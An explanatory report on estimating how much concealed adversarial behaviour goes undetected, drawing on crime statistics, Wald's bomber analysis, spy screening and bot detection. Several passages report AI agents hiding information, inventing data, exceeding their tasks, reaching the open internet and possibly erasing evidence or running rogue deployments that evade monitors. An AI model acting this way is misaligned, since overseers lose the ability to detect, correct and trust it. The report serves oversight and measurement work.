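# Estimating how much concealed adversarial behaviour goes undetected

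## What does a count of caught cases say about the uncaught ones?

Concealed adversarial behaviour is harmful activity that the people or systems responsible try to hide. Governments and hired firms run influence campaigns through fake accounts, employees pass secrets to a rival or a foreign state, and AI systems sometimes hide their actions from the people overseeing them. Anyone deciding how much to spend on stopping it wants to know how common it is. Usually the only available figure is the number of cases caught, and the true total is higher by an unknown amount.

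Statisticians have the same difficulty counting drug users, rare animals and terrorist plots. In *Estimating the size of a hidden finite set*, Cheng, Eck and Crawford (2018) call a set hidden when nobody can list its members directly or look up its size. Covert adversaries form such a set, and counts of them cover only part of it.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, counts the covert influence operations it removes. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) gives the total as "hundreds" since public reporting began, including 53 networks from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China. These figures rank countries by how many networks Meta's investigators found and traced, so a country whose operators hide well would rank lower than it should.

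Employers publish fewer such numbers. BBC News (2025) reported that Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, said the company had blocked more than 1,800 job applications from suspected North Korean agents, who use stolen or fake identities to get remote IT work and send their wages home. HR Grapevine's *Amazon warns HR as job applications from North Korean imposters surge* (2025) dates the count from April 2024 and also mentions an impostor exposed by a slight delay in a laptop's keystroke data. Amazon's count therefore consists mostly of attempts blocked before hiring, and nobody can infer from it how many other impostors were hired and now draw a salary.

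AI developers have begun to publish counts too. In September 2026, OpenAI released six reports of worrying behaviour by its models. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says the company observed the behaviour over the previous six months. In one case, a model instructed itself during training to invent missing data. In another, an agent (an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself) left itself a reminder to hide mismatched information. ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026) reports that all six cases came to light during training or evaluation, and quotes an analyst who notes that the disclosure process is internal and voluntary. The count therefore covers only the cases that OpenAI found in those settings and chose to publish.

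### The basic equation

Prevalence is the share of a defined population (accounts, employees, sessions, models) that shows the behaviour, caught or not. The detection rate, d, is the share of real cases that a detector or an investigation catches. Medical researchers call it sensitivity, and computer scientists call it recall. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of innocent cases that a detector flags. Because the two rates are fractions of different groups, a detector may do well on one and badly on the other.

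Let N be the true number of cases and C the number caught. Leaving false alarms aside for now, the count is

C = N × d

The number of caught cases, C, equals the total number of cases, N, multiplied by the detection rate, d. If d is the share of cases that investigators actually caught, this is true by definition. If d is each case's chance of being caught, it is true on average, and chance can push the actual count higher or lower. Either way, C is known, but N and d are not. Suppose an organisation has caught 40 cases. Since N = C/d, the total is 50 if d is 0.8 and 400 if d is 0.1. In a workforce of 100,000, that is a prevalence of 0.05% or 0.4%.

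| Detection rate d | Total N, given 40 caught | Hidden cases | Chance error on N (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 60 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 160 | 28 |
| 0.1 | 400 | 360 | 60 |
| 0.05 | 800 | 760 | 123 |

Hidden cases are real cases that no available source has caught, here N − C. An error in d changes their estimated number little when d is high, but much more when d is low, as it would be if concealment were good. Lowering d from 0.1 to 0.05 adds 400 cases. The last column shows the effect of chance. It assumes that every case has the same chance d of being caught, independently of the rest, which is the binomial model in Cheng and colleagues' review. Dividing the count by d gives an estimate of N that is right on average if d is known. Cheng and colleagues warn that when d is unknown, estimates can be unstable or even negative, and statisticians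 usually rely on priors.

A prior is a probability distribution that states what the analyst believes before seeing the data. Take one that makes d equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.8, and makes the probability of each N proportional to 1/N, a conventional way of claiming no knowledge of scale (it gives a total between 10 and 100 about the same weight as one between 100 and 1,000). For a fixed d, the chance of catching exactly C cases out of N is

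(N choose C) × d^C × (1 − d)^(N − C)

Multiply this by 1/N and add up over every N from C upwards, and the sum is 1/C, whatever the value of d. So a detection rate of 0.1 accounts for the 40 cases exactly as well as a rate of 0.8 does, and the analyst's beliefs about d after seeing the count are the beliefs held before. Given d, the average N is C/d. The expected total is therefore 40 times the average of 1/d:

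40 × ln(0.8/0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) ≈ 119

This is more than the 89 we get by dividing 40 by 0.45, the middle value of d, because low detection rates raise the estimate more than high ones lower it.

The expected total of 119 has a standard deviation of about 79, so it improves less on "somewhere between 50 and 400" than it appears to. About 94% of the variance comes from the prior on d, and the rest comes from chance. More data of the same kind would barely help. If the organisation had caught 4,000 cases instead of 40, the standard deviation would fall only from 67% of the expected total to 65%. The lower limit on d matters a great deal. Lowering it to 0.05 raises the expected total to 148, and lowering it to 0.01 raises it to 222. With no lower limit above zero, the expected total is infinite. Cheng and colleagues report a related result for an analyst who treats all values of N as equally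 likely beforehand. The calculation then gives a valid distribution only if the prior on d falls to zero as d approaches zero, which a flat prior from 0 to 1 does not do. To get a total at all, the analyst has to rule out near-perfect concealment, or at least discount it heavily.

### What counts as one case, and over what period

None of these symbols means anything until the unit of counting is fixed. Meta's report describes one Russian-linked network of 10 Facebook accounts, 7 Pages and 4 Instagram accounts, and one Israeli network of 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. Each network is one operation, but the second has 60 times as many accounts and Pages as the first. Totals can also mix kinds of behaviour. Meta's *Security* page lists more than 200 takedowns since 2017, a figure that combines influence operations, cyber espionage, groups that file mass complaints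 to silence other users, and "brigading", in which a crowd swarms a target.

The detection rate changes with the unit as well. Imagine a campaign of 100 fake accounts, each with a 5% chance of discovery, independently of the others. The chance that investigators find at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. The same detector then has a d of 0.05 for accounts and 0.994 for campaigns, and a company could truthfully quote either. (Real accounts in one campaign share habits and infrastructure, so they tend to be missed together and the second figure flatters the detector. Against that, an investigator who finds one account often uses it to find the rest.)

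Insider cases can be counted by person or by attempt. One operator with several stolen identities can file several applications, so Amazon's count of 1,800 may represent far fewer agents.

The choice of what to count is even harder for AI systems, because one model runs in millions of sessions. Early in September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged an episode it had not publicly disclosed, in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Outside researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), which could be counted as one incident or as 17,000 acts. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for closer review and found four models that had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned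 481 million transcripts*. Those four are a large share of the models the company has built, but the few transcripts involved are a tiny share of those searched.

The definition of the behaviour needs the same care. Anthropic attributed its incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the model disregarded evidence that it was on the real internet. Neither is deception in the ordinary sense, so a strict count of deceptive acts might leave them out. Test cases can also inflate a total. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI ran a monitor over tens of millions of records of its internal coding agents for five months, and about 1,000 conversations set off a moderate alert, but many of those came from staff provoking the models on purpose. Provoked cases can be useful for testing the monitor, but they belong in neither C nor N.

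The number of caught cases also depends on the time window. Cheng and colleagues describe a model of terrorist plots in which each plot stays hidden until it is carried out, and every plot has the same constant chance of becoming visible in each period. In such a model, d depends on the length of the window as well as on the detector. If a tenth of the remaining hidden cases surface each year, d is 0.10 after one year, 0.41 after five and 0.65 after ten. A fixed population of 400 would yield 40 caught cases, then 164, then 260, with no change in how anyone behaves or how hard anyone looks. Meta's tally goes back to 2017, Amazon's covers about twenty months and OpenAI's six, so their totals would not be comparable even if all three companies counted the same thing. An analyst must also decide whether to assign a spy who started in 2005 and was caught in 2020 to the first year, the last, or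 all the years between.

### The dark figure of crime

Criminologists ran into this problem as soon as governments began to publish crime statistics in the nineteenth century. They call the offences missing from the record the "dark figure" of crime. Some offences go unrecorded for ordinary reasons. The textbook chapter *The Dark or Hidden Figure of Crime* describes a man who did not report a theft because he did not want his friend arrested and had little hope of getting his property back.

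The Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet, who studied French court records around 1830, knew that only some offences reached the courts. He assumed a "nearly invariable relationship" between the offences known and judged and the unknown sum of all offences (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Statistics*). In the notation used here, he assumed that d is constant. If it is, C is proportional to N, and an official can compare years or provinces without knowing d. For example, if the count doubles, crime has doubled, although the total number of offences is still unknown.

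This is an identifying assumption, meaning that the data cannot test it and that the number of hidden cases, or in Quetelet's case even the change in that number, cannot be computed without it. It is also hard to satisfy, because d for crime is the product of the rates at several steps. If victims report half of all offences, the police make an arrest in 40% of those and the courts convict in half of the arrests, then convictions capture 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or a tenth, of the total. The ratio stays constant only if each of these rates stays the same or their changes happen to cancel out.

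Testing the assumption required information from outside the police and the courts. The first large victim surveys provided it in the 1960s, prompted by a US presidential commission on law enforcement. Albert Biderman's team asked residents of Washington, and Albert Reiss's team asked residents of Boston and Chicago, what crimes they had suffered, whether or not the police knew of them. In a 1967 article, "On exploring the 'dark figure' of crime", Biderman and Reiss cautioned that a new source selects cases in its own way, and that which crimes it reveals matters more than how many. Later researchers compared the survey figures with the official ones. Tyson reports in *A Model for Explaining the Discrepancy* that the two rates rise and fall together but are not perfectly correlated. Some of the mismatch must be survey error. Even so, the correlation only partly supports Quetelet's constant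 ratio, which may be good enough for rough comparisons but not for estimating a total.

### Counting an opponent who adapts

Victim surveys helped criminologists more than any other method to estimate uncounted crime. They work because the owner of a burgled house knows about the burglary. Someone who has argued online with a fake persona usually does not know it, and neither does a firm whose engineer is quietly copying files, so a survey would miss most of these cases.

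Adversaries also differ from the usual subjects of population estimates in that they can study the survey design and plan around it. Some animals grow wary of traps, and mild infections go unrecorded, but neither involves this kind of planning. Meta describes a network in France and Spain that avoided its rules on political advertising by running harmless patriotic advertisements first. Once the advertisements had built an audience, the operators slipped political posts into that audience's feeds. Meta also found links to freelancers who were probably working for Russian clients and hiding where the network came from, so concealment can distort the country totals even for operations that Meta catches.

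Operators also learn from being caught. By late 2024, Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that Meta first reported in 2022, was producing huge numbers of crude advertisements, most of which automated systems blocked before anyone saw them. In late January 2026 it went silent for more than a month, then returned in March with the same methods and a new target, Hungary. Meanwhile, the organisations behind it set up a series of smaller campaigns that worked differently. Such a split would raise the count of campaigns even if the same staff did the same amount of work. A detection rate measured on the old advertisements, which were easy to spot, may be far too high for the new campaigns.

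The detection rate, d, can change from one AI model to the next. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. If so, a value of d measured on last year's models is probably too high for this year's, and dividing the count of caught cases by it underestimates the total.

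Quetelet's assumption is therefore weakest here, where the people or systems under study have both a reason and the means to lower d. Meta cautions that, in its figures on malicious requests to its chatbot, "what we observe is shaped by where and how we look." Looking more in the same places with the same tools will raise C but leave d as uncertain as before. Every method of estimating the hidden cases, however elaborate, needs information about d from outside the count.

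## How do caught and published cases differ from hidden ones?

Hidden cases may differ from caught ones in kind as well as in number. The best-known study of this problem concerns American bombers in the Second World War. The armed forces wanted to know how easily enemy fire brought their planes down, but they could examine only the planes that came back. Wald (1980) worked out how to use the returning planes to learn about the missing ones in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, a set of wartime memoranda made public decades later. The returning planes are like caught cases because someone can inspect them, and the lost planes are like hidden cases.

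In the popular story, officers planned to armour the parts of planes with the most bullet holes, and Abraham Wald told them to armour the engines, where returning planes had the fewest. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found no advice about armour in Wald's memoranda. He did find a note by Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis, who recalled that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits and that Wald had seen why this was a mistake.

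### Inferring the damage to missing planes

In Wald's first example, which Marc Mangel and Francisco Samaniego used again in their 1984 guide to the memoranda, 400 planes fly a mission and 380 return. Of those, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, 4 have three, 2 have four and 2 have five. Let q be the chance that a plane survives a single hit. Wald imagined the enemy firing harmless dummy bullets, so that every plane would come home with all the hits due to it. With real bullets, only a fraction q of the planes due one hit return, only q² of those due two, and so on. Dividing each group of survivors by its chance of survival therefore gives the group's original size. Since 320 planes escaped without a hit, the original groups must add up to the other 80:

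32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80

The solution is q = 0.851, so each hit has about a 15% chance of bringing a plane down.

| Hits due | Planes that returned | Original size of group | Planes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320 | 320 | 0 |
| 1 | 32 | 37.6 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 20 | 27.6 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 380 | 400 | 20 |

The result assumes that enemy fire brought down every missing plane, with none lost to engine failure or lack of fuel. It also assumes that a hit is no more dangerous to a damaged plane than to an intact one, that no plane took more than five hits (the most found on any survivor), and that the mission was large enough for chance to be ignored.

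Wald then relaxed some of these assumptions. With a similar set of figures, he assumed that each hit lowered the chance of surviving the next one by between 10% and 20%, and could then only bound the chance of surviving the first hit between 0.844 and 0.974. In another example, with 500 planes, he allowed for random variation and got a 95% confidence interval for q of 0.801 to 0.912. *Gone with the Planes* (Fe, 2022) describes this as an early form of partial identification, in which the analyst reports the range of answers that the data and assumptions allow. Analysts later applied Wald's method to data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

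Wald also knew the total number of cases, which researchers studying covert behaviour do not. He knew that 400 planes had taken off and that exactly 20 were missing. His method for explaining what the visible cases look like is therefore more useful here than his method for counting the missing ones.

### The trait-share rule

In another of Wald's examples, 359 of 400 planes return, with 202 hits between them. The engines make up 26.9% of a plane's surface, so they should receive that share of all hits if hits land evenly. On the returning planes, they have only 19.3%. A plane's overall chance of surviving a hit is 0.85, and its chance of surviving a hit to an engine is 0.85 × 0.193/0.269, or 0.61. For the fuselage, which has more than its share of the hits on returning planes, the same calculation gives 0.95.

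The reasoning applies to any trait and any process that makes some cases visible:

share among caught cases = true share × (detection rate for that trait / overall detection rate)

Suppose 100 people run covert campaigns, half of them skilled and half clumsy, and investigators catch 5% of the skilled operators and 60% of the clumsy ones. On average, they catch 2.5 skilled operators and 30 clumsy ones, or 32.5% of the total. Skilled operators then make up about 8% of those caught, but 47.5 of the 67.5 still hidden, or about 70%. Someone who studied only the caught operators would conclude that nearly all operators are clumsy, even though most of the remaining threat comes from skilled ones.

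This is selection bias, a systematic difference between the cases one sees and all the cases there are. It is called survivorship bias when only cases that passed some filter are visible, as with the bombers. Differences in how easily cases are caught, known as unequal catchability, can also distort estimates of the total. A sample of caught operators ten times as large would have the same bias, with only about 8% of them skilled.

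### Four filters between a case and its publication

Outsiders usually study published cases, which have passed through more filters than caught ones. Someone has to look in the right place, notice the behaviour, attribute it (work out who was responsible) and publish the result. Suppose foreign and domestic influence campaigns are equally common and pass these steps at the rates below. Each rate applies only to the cases that passed the previous step.

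| Step | Foreign campaigns | Domestic campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Someone looks | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Someone notices | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Someone attributes | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Someone publishes | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| All four steps | 0.216 | 0.036 |

In this example, the rates for foreign and domestic campaigns differ by at most a factor of two at each step, but a foreign campaign is six times as likely to be published. Foreign campaigns would make up half of all campaigns but 86% of published ones. Investigators who look at the two kinds notice them equally often, so domestic operators are no better at hiding than foreign ones.

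### Archives of influence operations

All four filters affect research on influence operations. In 2021 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, held discussions with more than seventy investigators, platform employees, funders and others from eight regions. Participants from most regions said that governments, funders and the media paid too much attention to foreign operations, especially Russian ones. Many of those from South America, Africa and Europe thought that domestic actors were the most common culprits, and the South Americans found it hard to get money to investigate them. Social media companies also spread their investigators unevenly across countries and languages, and outsiders can see little of what circulates in encrypted messaging apps. Nobody had counted the operations, so the participants' view that domestic ones are more common is an impression. Their account of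 where money and staff go is better evidence, because they work with both.

A disclosure the following year showed how much such a focus can leave out. In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta removed two overlapping sets of accounts that promoted American and allied interests in the Middle East and Central Asia, and gave part of the data to outside researchers. *Unheard Voice* (2022), a joint report by the social media analysis firm Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, traced a series of campaigns over almost five years. It called them the most extensive covert pro-Western activity that open-source researchers had examined, in a field that had concentrated overwhelmingly on authoritarian states. Like earlier operations, the campaigns used computer-generated faces, posed as independent media and pushed hashtags. Because these methods were so ordinary, earlier studies probably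 missed the campaigns more because researchers were paying little attention to such activity than because the operators were especially skilled.

Skill matters more at the noticing stage. *Paths to Influence* (2023) points out that platforms' datasets contain only the operators they "successfully catch", which may bias the datasets towards less sophisticated tactics. *Five Myths About Influence Operations* (2026) compared archives of state campaigns with matched groups of ordinary users. It found that campaign accounts coordinated between 7 and 70 times as tightly, and concludes that coordination is a durable marker of such campaigns. But if the platform's investigators had used coordination to find the accounts, loosely coordinated campaigns would be missing from the archive, and the marker would look more reliable than it is.

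Attribution narrows the record further. The Carnegie Endowment notes that Twitter's public datasets covered only state-run operations that the company had acted against, which leaves out those run by parties, businesses and private individuals. A participant from Taiwan believed that some pro-Beijing material came from businesspeople acting without orders, and a dataset limited to state operations would exclude it. In *Manufactured Divisiveness*, Ferrara (2026) analysed 25 million tweets from seven campaigns in the Twitter archive, limited the findings to those campaigns, and added that traits missing from them might still be present elsewhere. Ferrara estimates that the seven campaigns represent only about three independent state attributions, so the sample is less varied than seven independent cases would be.

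Campaigns in an archive can also share a supplier. Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026), in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, studied the posting apps used in 43 operations that Twitter took down between 2018 and 2021. They found 48 apps with nearly identical names across 12 seemingly unrelated campaigns, and suspect that different clients had rented the same posting service. If so, an investigator who found one client could trace the service to others, but could not find a campaign with its own tools this way. The archive might therefore over-represent customers of shared services.

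Data on a published case can later become unavailable. Twitter no longer offers the archive that Pote and colleagues used, and it no longer lets outsiders collect the app data. *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations* (2026) started from a list of 944 Reddit accounts belonging to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake personas. Only 146 could be recovered, of which 96 were suitable for analysis. The remaining accounts tended to be ones that had posted a lot, so any average over those 96 describes the busiest part of an operation that was caught.

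### Convicted spies

Studies of convicted spies start from court records. For a spy to appear in them, a counter-intelligence service must suspect the person and find evidence that a court will accept, and the government must be willing to hold a trial that could expose its secrets. These records therefore omit some spies whom investigators identified. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who worked for the Soviet Union, fled to Moscow in 1963 and never stood trial. Anthony Blunt, another Soviet agent, confessed in 1964 in return for immunity, and the British public learned of it only in 1979.

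The filters can also distort the motives such a study finds. Suppose half of all spies work for money and half from political conviction. Suppose also that investigators catch 30% of the first group, because payments leave bank records, and 10% of the second. By the trait-share rule, 75% of the caught spies will have worked for money.

Comparing convicted spies with loyal colleagues still mixes the causes of spying with the causes of getting caught. If convicted spies drank more than their colleagues, drinking might have led them to spy, or it might only have made them careless and so easier to catch. A security office that concluded that drinking leads to spying would watch heavy drinkers more closely and catch more of the spies among them. The next study would then find a stronger link between drinking and spying, even though heavy drinkers were no more likely to spy than before.

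### METR's catalogue of AI incidents

Collections of AI incidents are newer and pass through similar filters. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them the agent both exceeded its task and tried to deceive, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

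| Where METR found the incident | Number |
|---|---|
| METR's own capability tests | 18 |
| Anthropic's published reports on its models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

Nearly half of the incidents come from Anthropic's reports because Anthropic publishes detailed accounts, so that share doesn't show whose models misbehave most. METR also chose its 18 incidents from a larger pool because they were interesting, having found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating.

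The companies had some control over what else became public. The catalogue began as part of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and information. Each company could withdraw without public notice until it approved any of its information for release, and each could redact what it had shared. METR acknowledges that it contested redactions only when it had a relatively strong reason, because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

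None of the 44 incidents involved an agent that effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its transcripts or other logs. METR infers that routine monitoring could have caught all of them if the companies had applied it. That inference is sound for these incidents, but we can learn little from them about how often agents erase evidence successfully, because people use transcripts and logs to find and describe such incidents. Fully successful erasure would leave METR with nothing to list. Its detection rate in the trait-share rule is therefore close to zero, and its share of the catalogue will be close to zero whether it is common or never happens. METR cautions that there may be much more severe incidents that companies did not catch or did not report.

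The observation still has some value, because erasure is hard to do perfectly. An agent may delete one log and miss a copy, and switching off a monitor leaves a gap that someone may notice. If agents often tried to erase evidence, some attempts should have worked for a while and then been discovered. METR's own tests are the most informative part of the catalogue on this question. METR kept the transcripts and was selecting the most interesting cases, so it is unlikely to have left out an agent that tampered with the record. None of those 18 cases involved such tampering, which suggests that detectable tampering was rare in METR's tests, though not that it was rare inside the companies. A count of failed attempts would be more useful, because failures leave evidence and METR's statement covers only effective steps.

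### Does a clumsy sample imply skilled cases elsewhere?

Catching mostly clumsy operators does not by itself show that skilled ones are at large, though people often conclude that it does. In the example of the 100 operators, 47.5 skilled ones stayed hidden, but that figure followed from the assumption that half of all operators were skilled. Suppose we know only that investigators caught 30 clumsy operators and 2.5 skilled ones, averaged over many such populations, and that they catch 60% of clumsy operators. Our estimate of the number of skilled operators then depends entirely on how hard we think they are to catch.

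| Detection rate for skilled operators | Skilled operators in total | Skilled share of all operators | Skilled operators still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 8% | 2 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 14% | 6 |
| 0.15 | 17 | 25% | 14 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 50% | 47.5 |
| 0.012 | 208 | 81% | 206 |

In the top row, skill is rare, and skilled operators are no harder to catch than anyone else. The caught cases fit that row as well as they fit the bottom one. Wald described the extreme version of this ambiguity. If every hit on the returning planes is in one area, then either the enemy never hits the other area or every hit there is fatal, and nobody can tell which from the returning planes alone. He resolved this with outside information about where hits land, either from the known spread of the guns' fire or from test shots with dummy bullets.

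If investigators have caught no skilled operators, that is evidence that none exist, although people often infer the opposite. If 50 skilled operators existed and each had a 5% chance of being caught, the chance of catching none would be 0.95^50, or about 8%. If none existed, it would be 100%. Catching none therefore favours there being no skilled operators over there being 50 by 13 to 1. If each had only a 0.1% chance of being caught, the ratio would be 1.05 to 1, which is almost no evidence. Believing that skilled operators exist requires a separate reason, such as knowing that an adversary has the training and money to do better than the operators who were caught.

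On the available evidence, skill was probably uncommon in past influence operations. The pro-Western campaigns that researchers had overlooked used the same methods as other campaigns. *Five Myths About Influence Operations* reports that the seven state campaigns it studied were thinly staffed, followed scripts and seldom adjusted to feedback. It also warns that an adversary using language models to learn from feedback would look different, so the past may be a poor guide.

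Evaluators can test the skill of AI models directly, without waiting to catch one, which is not possible with spies. In early 2026, METR tested the most capable internal models that the four companies shared. It concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not make it highly robust against efforts to find it and shut it down. Unless the models were hiding their abilities during the tests, this finding is stronger evidence than the 44 incidents that very skilled concealment was rare at the time. METR expected models to become substantially better at sustaining such a deployment within months.

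## How is a true rate estimated from a detector that makes mistakes?

Some organisations can run a detector on a whole population or a random sample of it. For example, an AI company can send every conversation to an automated monitor, and a social media platform can score every account. No case then stays hidden merely because nobody looked, but the detector still misses some real cases and flags some innocent ones. If the organisation knows how often the detector makes each mistake, it can estimate the prevalence from the share of conversations or accounts flagged.

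The detector flags a share d of the real cases and a share f of the innocent ones, so

flagged rate = prevalence × d + (1 − prevalence) × f

Subtracting f from both sides leaves prevalence × (d − f) on the right. Dividing by d − f then gives

prevalence = (flagged rate − f) / (d − f)

Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen correction, after the two researchers who set it out in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). They showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have a disease. AI researchers now use the same formula for "judges", language models that grade the output of other models. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for this use.

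Suppose a detector flags 2% of 100,000 accounts, catches 80% of real cases (d = 0.8) and wrongly flags 1% of innocent accounts (f = 0.01). The estimated prevalence is (0.02 − 0.01)/(0.8 − 0.01), or about 1.3%, which is about 1,266 accounts. Of the 2,000 flagged accounts, about 1,013 are real cases and 987 are innocent, and the detector misses another 253 real cases. If f is 2% instead, false alarms account for every flag and the estimate is zero.

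| False-alarm rate f | Prevalence if d = 0.4 | Prevalence if d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| 0.5% | 3.8% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 2.5% | below zero | below zero |

When the behaviour is common, the false-alarm rate f has little effect on the estimate. If the detector flagged half of all accounts, raising f from 1% to 2% would lower the estimate only from 62.0% to 61.5%. When the behaviour is rare, most of the uncertainty can come from f, and small samples don't measure f precisely enough. If reviewers label 1,000 innocent accounts and find 10 false alarms, the 95% interval for f runs from about 0.4% to 1.6%, and the prevalence could be from 0.5% to 2.0%. With 100 false alarms among 10,000 innocent accounts, the range for prevalence narrows to 1.0% to 1.5%.

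*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an AI judge to check whether items recommended by language models were in a catalogue. For a set of film data, it estimated the judge's false-alarm rate from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. A negative rate is impossible, so either chance distorted one of the inputs to the correction, or the judge's error rates were measured on a different kind of population from the one being corrected.

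The correction also needs d to be well above f. The formula divides any error in the flagged rate by d − f, so the estimate becomes unstable when this gap is small, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), the average gap was 0.41 when AI judges compared chat responses, but only 0.05 when they assessed whether code was correct. An error of one percentage point in the flagged rate would shift the estimate by 2.4 points in the first task and 20 points in the second.

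### Screening employees for spies

Employers who screen staff for spies are looking for something much rarer. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes a hypothetical test of 10,000 government employees, 10 of whom are spies, with a lie detector more accurate than the research gives reason to expect.

| How the examiners set the test | Spies flagged | Loyal employees flagged | Spies who pass |
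|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| To avoid false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 |

At the first setting, d is 0.8 and f is 1,598/9,990, or 16%. Investigators would have 1,606 suspects, of whom about one in 200 would be a spy. The second setting cuts f to 0.4% but misses most of the spies.

The low prevalence is the main cause of the trouble. If the same test, at the first setting, were given to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, it would flag 4,000 guilty people and 800 innocent ones, so 83% of those flagged would be guilty. The National Research Council calculated that prevalence affects the number of false alarms per spy far more than the test's accuracy or threshold does.

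The employer also could not use the test to estimate how many spies it has. Even if it knew that d was 0.8 and f was 16%, the number of false alarms would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 37. Dividing by d − f, or 0.64, gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 57 spies, when the true number is 10. A small mistake about f would add further error. With 1,606 employees flagged, an analyst who believed that f was 15.9% would estimate 25 spies, and one who believed it was 16.1% would estimate minus six.

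In practice, the employer would not know d or f either. The National Research Council based its accuracy figures on 57 studies, which all asked people about specific incidents, usually mock crimes. Screening questions are vaguer, so the council expected the polygraph to be less accurate in real screening. It also warned that people can learn to control the bodily responses that the polygraph measures. A foreign intelligence service has good reason to train its agents to do this, which would make d lowest for the spies the employer most needs to catch.

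A weak test can still be useful if a better one follows it, and doctors sometimes screen for rare diseases this way. The National Research Council knew of no accurate follow-up test for the polygraph, so everyone it flagged would need a detailed investigation. Before the Council finished its review, Congress told the Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, to revise its polygraph programme and take the review's results into account. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed ending polygraph screening as an option.

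### The dispute over social bots

A long dispute about Twitter also centred on false alarms. Social bots are automated accounts that pose as people to sway opinion, and hundreds of studies looked for them with Botometer, a program that scores accounts by their resemblance to known bots. Researchers typically picked a threshold and reported the share of accounts above it as the prevalence of bots. Keller and Klinger, for example, reported that the share of bots among the followers of seven German political parties rose from 7.1% to 9.9% during the 2017 election campaign.

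Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, repeated that analysis on followers in May 2019. Botometer flagged 51.8% of them at the same threshold and 67% at the more usual, lower one. They then took every 2,500th account from a sorted list of the 270,572 flagged at the higher threshold and inspected these 109 by hand. They found no social bots among them, or among the hundreds of flagged accounts they examined in all. Nearly all of the accounts belonged to ordinary people.

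They had also tested Botometer on accounts whose owners were certainly human. In April 2018 it flagged 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter. A year later it flagged only 0.4% of them, possibly because its developers had added those accounts to its training data. But it still flagged 12% of Nobel laureates and 36% of the staff of the German news agency dpa.

*Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) gives a more favourable view, citing an independent test in which an early version of Botometer correctly identified 92% to 99% of the accounts in three collections of spam bots. Botometer performed worse on unfamiliar types of bot in the same test, but according to the survey, a later version addressed this weakness.

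These percentages measure d, while the critics were mostly complaining about f, so both sides could be right. A detector with d = 95% and f = 10% would catch nearly all the bots in a collection of bots, but it would also flag a tenth of the accounts in a population that contained none. Even d was in doubt, because Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer missed 36% of one list of known bots and 61% of another.

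They also called the usual method circular, because researchers can get almost any prevalence they like by moving the threshold. That is true of the raw share of flagged accounts, but it would not be true of a properly corrected estimate, because a stricter threshold lowers d and f along with the flagged rate, and the formula accounts for all three. In practice, researchers couldn't make this correction, since f varied so much between groups of people and nobody had measured it for followers of German parties.

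The critics have the stronger argument about prevalence. Their sample of 109 flagged followers contained no recognisable bots, and it would probably have included at least one if more than about 3% of flagged followers had been recognisable bots. On that basis, recognisable bots flagged by Botometer would make up at most about 1.4% of all followers, compared with the 51.8% that a simple count would suggest.

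### Measuring the two error rates

The most direct way to measure d and f is to have people label a sample of cases. They usually label only the cases the detector flagged. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* describes the same habit in medical testing. Labelling flagged cases shows how many alarms are false, which is almost enough to work out f when real cases are rare. But it provides no information about d, because every missed case is among the unflagged ones.

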